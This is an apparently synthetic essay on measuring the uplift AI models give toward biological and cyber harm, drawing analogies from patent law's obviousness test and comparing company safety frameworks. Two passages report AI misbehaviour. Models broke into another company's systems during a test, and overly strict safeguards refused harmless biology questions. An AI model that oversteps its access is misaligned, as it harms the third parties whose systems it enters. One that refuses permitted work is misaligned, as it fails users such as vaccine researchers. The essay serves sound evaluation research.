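# Judging whether AI assistance gives real uplift, without hindsight bias

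## What uplift is and why it is hard to judge

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help someone do serious harm, for example by planning a biological attack or breaking into computer networks. AI companies run these tests before they release a model, and government institutes and outside firms also run some. The results matter because most large developers have published safety frameworks that set thresholds, which are levels of capability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. The thresholds are usually defined using some version of the word "help". A model helps someone if that person does better with it than they would have done without it.

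Many evaluations don't test whether people do better with the model than without it. Evaluators give the model exam questions, or they run red-teaming exercises, in which experts try to get dangerous material out of it. These methods can show that a model has dangerous knowledge, but not that it helps a person more than a search engine would, because the same material may be available in a library. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, complain that red-teaming exercises stop as soon as harmful content appears, and that the reports rarely include what a motivated person could do with ordinary tools.

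A study from Amazon shows that the two questions can have different answers. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, asked people with a little scientific education to write attack plans in four weapon categories, some with a model and some with only a search engine. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones were written with the model. Plans from people with the model sometimes earned ratings comparable to expert instruction, but the researchers confirmed a material gain over the search engine in only one of the four categories.

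### The definition

Uplift is the change in what a given person can achieve that is due to having a model. For a task that people either pass or fail, it is a difference between two probabilities:

uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success without the model)

The person, the task, the other tools and the time allowed are the same on both sides. Only the model differs. The second term is the baseline. Some researchers prefer to divide, as Vaccaro and colleagues do:

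uplift ratio = P(success with the model) ÷ P(success without the model)

Despite the name, uplift can be zero or negative, since a model that misleads a beginner lowers their chance of success. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 researchers experienced in such studies, calls the term a misnomer for that reason. Usage also varies. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the UK's AI Safety Institute ties the word to bad actors and real-world harm, while OpenAI has used it for the improvement from one model version to the next, which involves no human. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) defines a related term, marginal risk, as the increase in risk that a model causes over some baseline. Risk depends on how many people would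 try and how bad the result would be, while uplift concerns only what a person is able to do.

Suppose a thousand people with no training in biology get two days and a search engine to complete a difficult laboratory plan, and 100 succeed. Another thousand people just like them get the same time and search engine, plus a model, and 250 succeed. The success rate is 10% without the model and 25% with it, so the uplift is 15 percentage points and the ratio is 2.5.

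A third way to report the same result, the odds ratio, causes confusion. The odds of success rose from 1:9 to 1:3, so the odds ratio is 3, which looks bigger than the 2.5-fold increase in the success rate but describes the same people. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices without, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, a ratio of roughly 3.5.

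Ratios can also mislead when the baseline is small. A rise from 0.1% to 0.5% is fivefold but adds only four successes per thousand attempts. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues for measuring risk in absolute terms, because if fatal heart attacks and fatal shark attacks both rose by 5%, heart attacks would account for nearly all the extra deaths. If nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign of a new capability that deserves the highest scrutiny. That is reasonable if the true baseline is zero, but a small study cannot establish that. With a true success rate of 10%, a group of ten people will produce no successes about 35% of the time.

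We can now hold the new model fixed and change only what people have without it. For simplicity, we assume that someone with the new model succeeds 25% of the time, whatever else they can use.

| Resources without the new model | Success without it | Success with it | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A university library, no internet | 1% | 25% | 24 points | 25 |
| A search engine | 10% | 25% | 15 points | 2.5 |
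| A search engine and last year's AI model | 22% | 25% | 3 points | 1.1 |

If the company's rule is to add safeguards at ten points or more, the new model needs them in the first two rows but not in the last, although its abilities are the same in every row. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed noted that programmers already had autocomplete before AI coding assistants, so the effect measured in studies of those assistants is "always relative to something".

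The last row has a further problem. Suppose each new model adds eight percentage points to its predecessor's success rate, starting from the search engine's 10%. No release breaks the ten-point rule, yet after five releases half of all novices succeed. Measured against the search engine, the second model would already have broken the rule. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns of this pattern, in which every model looks safe compared with the one before while the total danger grows.

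So an uplift figure on its own is close to meaningless. *Principles and Guidelines* suggests testing any uplift claim by trying to restate it with the population, task, kind of access, effect size, alternative and period all specified. The invented result passes this test, because we can say that two days' access to the model raised completion of this task by 15 points among people without biology training, compared with a search engine alone.

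### Novices, practitioners and who is compared with whom

Discussions of uplift slide between three comparisons, and each answers a different question.

One comparison is between novices with the model and novices without it. This measures uplift in the strict sense, which applies to people with little or no training. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, ten novices from outside the sciences took a test of virology troubleshooting and averaged 0.277 with models and 0.051 with the internet alone.

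Another comparison sets novices with the model against people with ordinary working skill in the field who don't have it. This shows whether the model can substitute for training. It doesn't measure uplift as defined above, because the person changes along with the tools. On the same virology test, novices with models outscored experts without them, who scored 0.222. On a molecular biology test, the novices scored lower, with 0.253 against the experts' 0.325. The comparison was not quite even, because the experts were specialists with somewhat more than ordinary skill, and they had 15 to 30 minutes per question.

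The remaining comparison is between practitioners with the model and practitioners without it. Anthropic ran this comparison for the April 2026 system card, or safety document, of its Claude Mythos Preview model. Biologists with PhD-level training wrote a detailed laboratory protocol, twelve with the model and six with only the internet. The group with the model produced significantly better protocols, though nobody produced a complete one.

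These comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose novices succeed at a task 1% of the time alone and 12% with a model, while practitioners succeed 40% of the time alone and 70% with it. The model leaves novices well short of the practitioners' 40%, but it still helps both groups considerably, adding 11 points for novices and 30 for practitioners. Conversely, on an easy task, a novice with a model may beat a practitioner while gaining almost nothing from the model, because the novice could already nearly do the task alone.

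The relevant comparison depends on the threshold. Anthropic has one threshold for help to people with basic technical backgrounds and another for help to expert-backed teams seeking novel weapons. Evidence about one group does not settle the question for the other.

### Measured and judged baselines

A person can attempt a task for the first time only once, either with a model or without one. For someone who used the model, the baseline is how they would have done without it. Evaluators can't observe that baseline, but they have two ways to estimate it.

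Researchers can measure uplift with a control group. They randomly assign half the participants to use the model and take the other half's success rate as the baseline. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so the comparison estimates only average uplift. A gain of 15 percentage points might mean that everyone's chance of success rose somewhat, or that 15 in every 100 people went from no chance of success to certain success. This difference matters considerably for a threshold about dangerous individuals.

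Control groups also have problems. Control participants can now open a chatbot on a phone, and Paskov and colleagues' interviewees doubted how well volunteers represent attackers. Samples are often small. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), five of 76 control participants finished the core laboratory work, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to about 14%. In Gupta and colleagues' study, one group wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model on a second day, but no group revised without it. The improvement therefore includes any gain from the second day's work alone.

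The alternative is to ask experts in the field. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had more than a dozen experts probe the model and grade its uplift from 0 to 4, where 0 means nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search. The median grade was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time. To give a grade, an expert has to estimate what the textbooks and the search would have yielded, and that estimate is a baseline even though it never appears as a number. Anthropic also sets its comparison at the tools of 2023, but a control group in 2026 searches the web of 2026, so any study design requires some judgment about the baseline.

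Judged baselines are common because trials are slow and expensive. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven AI companies and lists a trial only at Anthropic. Even Anthropic relies heavily on judgment. The outside reviewer MCNAIR concluded in September 2026 that Anthropic's decision on novel weapons for Claude Mythos 5.1 depended mostly on the model's failures in red teaming by experts and non-experts.

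A trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that uplift is hard to estimate, even for people who do the task every day. Over the weeks of the trial, participants without models came to believe more strongly that a model would have helped them, while participants with models came to believe less strongly that the models were helping. Each group experienced only one side of the comparison and had to guess at the other.

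Experts who know the solution are also prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome more foreseeable once it is known. When a couple separates, for example, their friends may sincerely agree that the signs had been there for years, though none of them would have predicted it a few months earlier, because they can't get back to what they knew then. Psychologists have measured this effect since the 1970s, along with the related curse of knowledge, which is the difficulty informed people have in estimating what less informed people know or can do. Courts and patent examiners have long faced the same problem when deciding whether an invention was obvious, so they ask whether it would have been obvious to an imaginary "skilled person" working before the invention was public.

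An expert who reads a model's correct answer will find it hard to judge whether a novice would have found it with a search engine. The expert knows which terms to search for and which of forty conflicting pages to trust, so the search looks short. The expert therefore overestimates what the novice could do without the model and underestimates the uplift.

The error may not always run that way. The same expert also has to guess how far a novice would get with the model, and may overestimate this by mentally repairing gaps in its advice that would have stopped a beginner. Suppose the true success rate is 10% without the model and 25% with it, an uplift of 15 points. An expert who guesses 30% and 35% sees an uplift of 5 points, while one who guesses 15% and 60% sees 45. Several of Anthropic's red-teamers remarked that the model helps most where the user knows least, but one red-teamer cautioned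 that people may simply miss its errors outside their own field.

### What each error costs

If an evaluator dismisses real help as something anyone could have found, the developer releases the model with weaker safeguards than it needs, and people who would have failed without the model succeed. If the developer has published the model's weights, the files that let anyone run it, it cannot withdraw the model. Vaccaro and colleagues consider missing real help the worse mistake and want studies large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters for safety. They give a fivefold ratio as an example of such an effect, which seems too lax unless the baseline success rate is tiny. If 10% of people succeed without the model, a fivefold increase means 50% succeed with it, and a study sized to detect that increase could easily miss a rise to 25%.

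The opposite error is to credit the model with what was already easy, which can lead to safeguards that block harmless requests. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026 with safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, it admitted that they were "stricter than would be ideal" and sometimes caught harmless requests. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi described a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions that sent the user to an older model. These examples don't show that Anthropic overrated the uplift. In its June 2026 system card, the company judged that Mythos 5, the same underlying model, could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. But overly strict safeguards hinder ordinary users, including vaccine researchers, just as much when the danger is real as when it isn't.

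How sure an evaluator needs to be depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is 20 times as bad, safeguards are worth having once the chance that the model is over the threshold passes 1 in 21, or about 5%. Nobody has a good estimate of the actual ratio. In practice, developers have leaned towards caution. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some added safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would help novices.

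This kind of caution doesn't help when the baseline is high, though. If the control group does almost as well as the group with the model, the task is dangerous, but not because of the model. If the model were restricted, nearly everyone who could do harm before could still do it, so controlling materials and equipment would be more useful.

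## Patent law's skilled person and its date rule

To earn a patent, an invention must be new, and it must also be something that ordinary practitioners in the field would not have come up with anyway. Patent examiners and judges therefore have to work out what people would have done without a solution that they themselves have already seen. An evaluator who estimates a baseline faces much the same task. In *Graham v. John Deere Co. of Kansas City* (1966), still the leading American case, the U.S. Supreme Court traced the rule back to 1851, when it threw out a patent on doorknobs made of clay or porcelain instead of wood or metal. The Court explained that the rule is meant to pick out the inventions that nobody would have devised or disclosed without the promise of a patent.

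Nobody seems to have published an attempt to apply the patent test to uplift studies, so the comparison is an analogy, and it fails in some important respects.

### The statute and the Graham inquiries

The rule is now in 35 U.S.C. § 103, *Conditions for patentability; non-obvious subject matter*. An applicant gets no patent if, given the prior art, the invention as a whole "would have been obvious before the effective filing date" to a person having ordinary skill in the field. Prior art is everything publicly known before the date that counts. That date is now the effective filing date, roughly the day the inventor first filed an application describing the invention. For older patents, it is the date the inventor made the invention. Whether the inventor got there by luck in an afternoon or through ten years' work is irrelevant.

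The date matters because a successful invention changes what practitioners know. Competitors copy it, textbooks explain it, and within a few years students can reproduce it. If judges asked what practitioners know at the time of trial, nearly every good invention would eventually count as obvious.

In *Graham*, the U.S. Supreme Court set out how to apply the statute. Judges first establish what the prior art contained, how the invention differs from it, and what level of skill was ordinary in the field. They then use those facts to decide whether the differences would have been obvious, which is a question of law. They may also look at secondary considerations, such as whether others had tried and failed.

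The patent in that case covered a clamp for plows that work in stony ground. The inventor already held a patent on a similar clamp, and the new design mainly moved the shank, the bar that carries the blade, from above a hinge plate to below it. In court, he argued that this let the shank flex along its whole length and absorb shocks better, a benefit he had not pressed before the Patent Office. The justices held the patent invalid because a reasonably skilled person would have found the change obvious.

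The US Patent and Trademark Office's *Examination Guidelines for Determining Obviousness Under 35 U.S.C. 103* (2024) give examiners five factors to consider when deciding what level of skill is "ordinary": the type of problems in the field, earlier solutions to them, the speed of innovation, the sophistication of the technology and the education of the people who work in the field. In a dispute over car pedals, for example, the trial court defined the skilled person as someone with a mechanical engineering degree, or equivalent experience, and familiarity with pedal control systems.

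Such a description leaves a lot open. Meara (2002), in *Just Who Is the Person Having Ordinary Skill in the Art*, complained that the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, had listed factors but given "remarkably little guidance" on them. The level of skill chosen can decide a case, because more inventions look obvious to a more skilled person. The USPTO also lets examiners use their own technical expertise to describe what this person knows. This is sensible but risks the curse of knowledge, because an examiner who finds something easy may assume that ordinary practitioners do too.

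### A reason to combine

Most inventions combine things that already exist. Anyone who has seen the finished invention can find each part in earlier work and declare the combination obvious. To prevent this, the Federal Circuit developed a rule that a combination was obvious only if the prior art, the nature of the problem or the knowledge of practitioners had taught, suggested or motivated it.

The car pedal dispute became the test of that rule. Teleflex held the rights to a patent on an adjustable pedal with an electronic sensor mounted on a fixed pivot. Its competitor KSR had added a sensor to its own adjustable pedal, and argued that the patent was invalid because the combination was obvious. An earlier patent, Asano, already described an adjustable pedal with a fixed pivot. Another, Smith, advised mounting sensors on a part that doesn't move, so that the wires wouldn't chafe. The Federal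 Circuit nevertheless sided with Teleflex. Asano's inventor had been trying to solve a different problem, keeping the force needed to press the pedal constant, so the court concluded that a designer would have had no reason to start from that pedal.

In *KSR International Co. v. Teleflex Inc.* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed this decision. The justices wrote that a skilled person is "a person of ordinary creativity, not an automaton", and can use a pedal for something other than its original purpose. Carmakers were moving to computer-controlled engines, which need electronic pedals, so designers had a strong commercial reason to add sensors to existing designs, whether or not this was suggested in any document. The justices also accepted that a solution may be obvious because it was obvious to try, if there was a need to solve the problem and "a finite number of identified,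 predictable solutions".

The justices kept the search for a reason. They called the older rule a "helpful insight" and objected only to its rigid use. They repeated that a combination is not obvious merely because each part was known, and they wanted judges to explain their reasoning. They also cited a case about a battery that used electrodes the existing literature had warned against. The inventor kept that patent because a skilled person who believed the literature would have avoided those electrodes.

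The justices told judges to be careful about hindsight but rejected "rigid preventative rules" that shut out common sense. When Teleflex argued that nobody would have built on Asano, an older pedal, because it was bulky and expensive, the justices replied that judging it against the new pedal was itself hindsight.

A comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, *Leading Cases* (2007), found this inadequate. It argued that hindsight enters an obviousness decision twice, first when the judge decides what the skilled person knew and again when deciding what that person would have found obvious. Experiments with mock jurors support its complaint that a general reminder to be careful does little about either. In an uplift evaluation, an expert can likewise overestimate what a novice would have read, and then what the novice would have made of it.

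### Could and would

The European Patent Office asks a similar question in a more fixed order. The examiner picks the most promising starting point in the prior art, works out what technical problem the invention solves over it, and asks whether a skilled person facing that problem would have arrived at the invention. The examiner has to find something that would have prompted the person to make the change in the hope of some improvement, because it isn't enough that the person could have made it.

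Suppose a published method usually fails, and the literature describes twenty possible changes, only one of which fixes it. A practitioner could make any of them, but if nothing showed beforehand which one would work and there is time to try three, the chance of success is 3 in 20, or 15%. An expert who already knows the answer may estimate a much higher chance, because the fix was published and anyone could have made it.

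In 1986, the Canadian judge James Hugessen wrote that an expert witness who says "I could have done that" needs a satisfactory answer to the question "Why didn't you?" The law firm Smart & Biggar quotes the passage in an article on hindsight.

The baseline in an uplift evaluation is how often people would succeed without the model, not just whether they could, because a capable person still fails if they pick the wrong approach. In the example, a model that identifies the right change may raise success from 15% to nearly 100%, even though it adds nothing to the published literature.

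### Showing the expert the patent last

Lawyers usually give an expert witness the patent and the relevant prior art before the expert forms an opinion, so the expert has to imagine not knowing the solution. In the 2020 case *Akebia v FibroGen*, the English judge Richard Arnold pointed to the benefits of a different order, which psychologists call sequential unmasking. As Smart & Biggar describe it, the lawyers first ask the expert what people in the field generally knew. They then show the expert the prior art and ask what steps to solve a given problem would have been obvious in light of it. The expert sees the patent only after answering.

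This method, staged disclosure, has a clear advantage over a warning because an expert who hasn't seen the solution can't be influenced by it and doesn't have to try to ignore it. The order of the questions also addresses both points where hindsight can enter, because the expert describes what the field knew before judging what people would have done with that knowledge.

It is harder to carry out than it sounds. In a small field, the experts may already know the invention. The question can also give the answer away. Asking "How would you stop the wires on this pedal from chafing?" strongly hints that the wires are what matters. So can the choice of documents. If a lawyer searches the archive with the patent in hand and passes on only the two documents that together make up the invention, the expert has little left to work out. Smart & Biggar note that courts have criticised this kind of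 selection, and argue that a proper search should also bring up the other paths people might have taken.

For an uplift evaluation, the stages would be the task, what the person could have found, and then the model's answer. Anthropic's expert graders worked in the opposite order, probing the model before they judged what it added.

### The test applied to a model

Each part of the obviousness test has a counterpart in an uplift evaluation.

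| Question | Patent case | Uplift evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the person? | A practitioner of ordinary skill in the field | The kind of person the threshold describes, with stated training and experience |
| What does the person know? | All the relevant prior art | What such people already know, plus what they can find with the tools and time allowed |
| At what date? | Before the effective filing date | At a stated date, without the model or anything that came from it |
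| What has been added? | The differences between the invention and the prior art | The parts of the model's answer that the person did not already have |
| Why try this? | A need, hint or commercial demand that would have led to this solution | A reason to choose this approach over others that looked just as good beforehand |

The first row needs the most care because the skilled person resembles a competent practitioner, while many thresholds concern novices. The evaluator should define the person's level of training before looking at the model's answers. Otherwise, an evaluator who sees that a step is simple for a trained biologist can easily assume a little more training for the novice without acknowledging the change.

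The date rule works well for uplift evaluations too. After a company releases a model, users post its answers online, where search engines can find them. An evaluator who tests the baseline a year later may conclude that the information was easy to find before the release, when in fact it came from the model's answers. Evaluators can avoid this mistake by using a search index or a set of documents from before the release, or at least by checking when each page appeared.

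But patent law judges obviousness as of one date, so an invention that was not obvious then does not become obvious later, whereas uplift can change over time. If a textbook publishes the missing step next year, the same model will help people less, and an evaluator may reasonably lower the estimate. The date used for an uplift estimate can therefore differ between decisions.

A malicious person's motive to cause harm doesn't explain why they would choose one technical route out of many. In *KSR*, the wish to build an electronic pedal didn't by itself determine where designers would put the sensor, and the U.S. Supreme Court relied on specific advice in earlier patents for that part. An evaluator who thinks a novice would have found the right approach should be able to name a similar source, such as a standard introductory text that recommends it.

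### The skilled person has read everything

The analogy fails most seriously in the second row of the table. The USPTO says the skilled person is "presumed to have known the relevant art". A document counts only if an interested person with ordinary skill could have found it with reasonable diligence. But once it counts, the law treats the skilled person as knowing it, regardless of how much work it would have taken to find.

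Nobody believes that real practitioners know all the prior art. Patent law presumes that the skilled person does because of the purpose of patents. In *Graham*, the U.S. Supreme Court explained that a patent must not take existing knowledge away from the public. That is a good reason to refuse a monopoly on something already described in a library book, even if nobody has opened it, but it doesn't show that a particular novice would have found the book.

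Even professional searchers miss relevant documents. The Patent Office granted the pedal patent partly because the inventor had not listed Asano and the examiner never considered it. AI search doesn't necessarily solve this problem. IPWatchdog's *The USPTO’s AI Agenda* (2026) describes a pilot programme in which an AI tool sends applicants up to ten documents that may bear on their invention. One attorney found that three of the ten were barely relevant and the other seven "missed the mark by miles". This is one complaint about one tool, but it concerns a task that the law assumes the skilled person has completed perfectly.

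Real people have to find the right documents, notice which ones are wrong and fit the rest together, and this is much of what a model does for them. Suppose a task depends on five facts, each in a different public document, and nobody succeeds without all five. A practitioner who has all five succeeds 60% of the time. In the time allowed, the practitioner has a 70% chance of finding each fact with a search engine and a 95% chance with a model. If these chances are independent:

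success with the search engine = 0.7⁵ × 0.6 ≈ 10%

success with the model = 0.95⁵ × 0.6 ≈ 46%

The uplift is about 36 percentage points. But under the patent standard, the practitioner knows all five facts from the start, so the success rate is 60% with or without the model. The uplift is then zero by assumption, so no experiment could have shown otherwise.

It is the same mistake to estimate a model's uplift by pointing out that its answer contains only public information. That may be true, and it would be a good argument against granting a patent, but the estimate leaves out the work of finding the information and putting it together.

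Canadian courts use a version that is easier to adapt. Smart & Biggar's list of factors includes what the skilled person would know or be "reasonably able to obtain", how much time and effort the work took, and whether that effort was routine. An evaluator can consider the same factors for a novice with a search engine.

The literal standard does have one use, which is to detect help beyond retrieval. A model that helps a practitioner who already has every relevant document is contributing something else, such as a new idea or better judgment about what to do next. In the example, an evaluator could give another group the five documents and no model. If that group succeeded 60% of the time and a group with both the documents and the model succeeded 80% of the time, the extra 20 points could not come from search. This may be the more important number for a threshold about novel weapons.

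### Verdicts and error costs

Patent law treats an invention as either obvious, and therefore unpatentable, or not obvious, whereas uplift is a matter of degree. Suppose "obvious" meant that more than half of practitioners would have reached the solution. A solution that 55% would have reached and one that 95% would have reached would both be obvious, although a model could add up to 45 percentage points in the first case and only five in the second.

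The problem gets worse when a task has many steps. If 90% of practitioners would get each of ten steps right, every step looks obvious. But if the steps are independent, only about 35% of practitioners would get all ten right. Patent law has a partial safeguard, since the statute requires judges to consider the invention "as a whole". An expert who checks a model's answer line by line for what a novice would have known has no such safeguard.

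Courts also can't test obviousness by experiment, because by the time a case is heard the invention is public and most practitioners in the field have heard of it. The judge has to imagine someone who hasn't. Evaluators of AI assistance can often recruit people who don't know the answer and see what they do. The patent test is therefore most useful to them when they can't run an experiment, for example because the task is too dangerous or the decision can't wait.

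The consequences of error differ too. A wrongly granted patent lets its owner charge the public for something it would have had anyway, and in *KSR* the U.S. Supreme Court warned that such patents hold back progress. A wrongly refused patent deprives an inventor of a reward and may discourage others. Hindsight makes judges more likely to refuse patents. A court that thinks there are too many weak patents may tolerate some of this bias, and *Leading Cases* suggests that the justices may have seen excessive patenting as the more pressing problem.

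Hindsight about what people could have done without AI makes evaluators more likely to miss real help. If that is the worse mistake, evaluators have more reason to restrain hindsight than the justices did in *KSR*, and should not simply copy the Court's relaxed approach.

Evaluators shouldn't copy the Federal Circuit's old rule either. If they accepted a step as part of the baseline only when a document spelled it out, the model would get credit for the common sense that a competent person brings to a task. A better rule to borrow is the USPTO's, which lets examiners rely on common sense but requires them to support it with evidence and a reasoned explanation. The USPTO cites a 2016 ruling that this matters particularly when the missing piece "goes to the heart of an invention". By that standard, an expert who claims that a novice would have googled the hardest step of a task should say what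 the novice would have searched for, what would have come up and why the novice would have believed it.

### A skilled person with AI tools

Patent offices now have to decide whether the skilled person uses AI. A skilled person with AI could search more documents in more fields, so more inventions would be obvious.

The US Patent and Trademark Office began asking the public in 2019 whether AI changes the level of ordinary skill. Some commenters thought it did not, because a machine is not a person. Others expected ordinary skill to rise as AI tools spread, as it had with earlier technologies, although some of them warned that AI had not yet reached every field. In 2023, some commenters proposed that anything an AI contributed to an invention should automatically count as obvious.

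In April 2024, the Office published a longer request for comments in the Federal Register (2024). The Office asked how examiners should determine which AI tools are in common use, and whether they should presume that a skilled person in a given field knows and uses them. It also questioned whether the presumption of complete knowledge still made sense when AI can produce vast numbers of documents that no human has ever read. A public listening session followed, announced in the USPTO's *Impact of the Proliferation of AI on Prior Art and PHOSITA* (2024). PHOSITA is lawyers' shorthand for a person having ordinary skill in the art.

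Later guidance dealt mainly with other questions. According to IPWatchdog, the Office issued new inventorship rules in November 2025 that treat AI as a tool, comparable to laboratory equipment. Those rules help settle who the inventor is, but not what an ordinary practitioner could have done with the same tool. The Office has so far kept the traditional view of the skilled person. Vorys' *USPTO PHOSITA Still Not a Person with an All-Knowing AI Tool*, a law firm's note on a public briefing, reports that officials said the Office's own AI models apply a conventional standard, which does not assume that the person uses a wide-ranging AI tool. The officials also said they were watching the courts for changes.

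An evaluator makes the same choice when deciding what the control group may use. The conventional skilled person corresponds to a participant with a search engine and no chatbot, and the skilled person with AI to a participant with last year's model. Patent examiners can reasonably look for what is common in a field, because they are trying to describe ordinary practice. For uplift, that is only one possible baseline, since comparing against last year's model doesn't measure how much successive releases have added in total.

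The Federal Register request also included a question about what examiners should do if the skilled person may use an AI model, but the date that counts is several years ago and the model was trained on more recent information. An evaluator who wants a 2023 baseline has the same problem with a control group that uses a 2026 chatbot. Limiting the group to documents from 2023 won't help because the chatbot was trained on later ones, so the date has to apply to the tools as well as the documents.

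## The baselines in company safety frameworks and laws

Anyone who sets a threshold based on uplift has to answer much the same questions as in the patent test: whose ability counts, which tools that person already has, and as of what date. They also have to decide how much help is too much. Companies and legislators have answered these questions differently and left some open.

### How companies word the comparison

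OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, sets its baseline at a fixed date, much as patent law does. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the High level in biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so the baseline includes textbooks and search engines but not the chatbots people use now. The framework defines novices as people with a basic technical background in a relevant subject. OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches the High level without strong safeguards.

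OpenAI still uses the 2021 date. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which sets out how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union, repeats the wording. However, OpenAI is revising the older framework. In August 2026, Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that OpenAI no longer thought the framework fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test, and a forthcoming model called Astra seemed close to OpenAI's highest threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's own announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dealt with monitoring, alignment and security, and did not mention the 2021 baseline.

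The 2026 document also has a lower tier, for models that offer "minimal advantage" over public information or search engines, but it gives no date for this comparison. Search engines now return AI-written answers, so a model could add little to what the public can find in 2026 and still help novices a great deal compared with 2021. Such a model would fit both tiers. OpenAI presumably means the higher tier to apply, but it would be better to use the same date in both.

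When OpenAI applies the threshold, it relies heavily on tests that involve no novices. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four tests of Astra's laboratory knowledge, with pass marks based on experts' scores. On 322 questions about virology troubleshooting, Astra scored about 56%, against a pass mark of 31%. On another test, it passed the 80% mark only because OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, which raised its score from 63% to 90%. Astra passed three of the four tests, so OpenAI took the precaution of treating it as High, and added that laboratory uplift studies might change this conclusion.

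This is a cautious way to apply the threshold, but scores on written tests don't measure how much a novice gains over the tools available in 2021. OpenAI also treated ChatGPT agent, an earlier product, as High when it launched, while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help novices.

It is also unclear how much help the threshold requires. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on an online forum, points out that the threshold could refer to enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. If a million novices tried, a hundred would succeed under the first reading and all million under the second.

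Other large developers don't specify a date. In the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind asks whether a model gives people with low to medium resources enough uplift to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Meta's 2025 framework reserves its highest level for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Amazon asks whether a model gives "material uplift" beyond other publicly available research or tools, enough that a non-expert could reliably produce and use a weapon.

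| Company and threshold | Who is helped | Compared with which tools | Date | How much help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | All tools then available | 2021 | "Meaningful" |
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with, for example, a science degree | Not stated | Not stated | "Significantly help" |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-funded team with recent PhDs | For example, the best AI models of the time | 2023, as an example | Enough to replace a world-leading specialist |
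| Google DeepMind | People with low to medium resources | Not stated | Not stated | Enough for additional severe harm |
| Meta, highest level | Depends on the scenario | Existing tools | Not stated | Enough to make the scenario possible |
| Amazon | A non-expert | Public research and tools | Not stated | "Material" |

Amazon doesn't define "material", so even if a trial such as Amazon's estimates a gain, somebody still has to decide whether 5 points or 20 would be material. The baseline is also unclear. Publicly available tools presumably include rival companies' chatbots, in which case the baseline rises whenever a rival releases a better one. Amazon's own trial used a search engine as the comparison, which is a lower baseline and therefore a stricter test for the model.

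Vague thresholds are common. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies on how well they had adopted practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. The scores cover only written commitments, so some companies may have unpublished figures. But outsiders can't check a decision against these, and a company can change them after seeing the results.

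### Novel and non-novel weapons

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets separate thresholds for existing (non-novel) and new weapons. A model crosses the non-novel threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. The policy doesn't specify a baseline for this threshold.

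The threshold for novel weapons is more precise. A model crosses it if a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs could use the model to do work, from design to deployment, that would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Anthropic gives "hundreds" as an example of a small number, and a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023 as an example of what "otherwise" means. The weapons must be able to cause harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

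The policy contains no list of existing weapons and no rule about how different a weapon must be to count as novel. In practice, Anthropic's threshold depends mostly on how scarce the expertise is. An evaluator has to ask how many people could have led the project and whether the model can replace them, whereas a patent examiner decides whether an invention is new by searching for an earlier disclosure of it.

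This means nobody has to catalogue dangerous designs to decide what is new, but it leaves some cases unclear. A model might give decisive help to a team of PhDs trying to make a weapon that already exists, but little help to people with undergraduate degrees. The non-novel threshold concerns people with basic backgrounds, and the other threshold concerns novel weapons, so neither clearly applies. It is also unclear whether a small variation on an existing weapon counts as novel if a competent team could devise it without the model. The variation is new in the ordinary sense, but the model hasn't replaced a rare specialist.

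Anthropic has changed this threshold over time. According to its policy's version history, in March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could "substantially uplift" moderately resourced state programmes (Anthropic, 2026). In May 2026 it revised the novel-weapons threshold to more closely match the threat it was worried about. The choice between "uplift" and "substitute" can matter a lot. Suppose a team has a 2% chance of success alone, 10% with the model and 30% with a leading specialist. The model makes the team five times as likely to succeed, which many people would call substantial uplift, but it is a poor substitute for the specialist.

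### What the laws exclude

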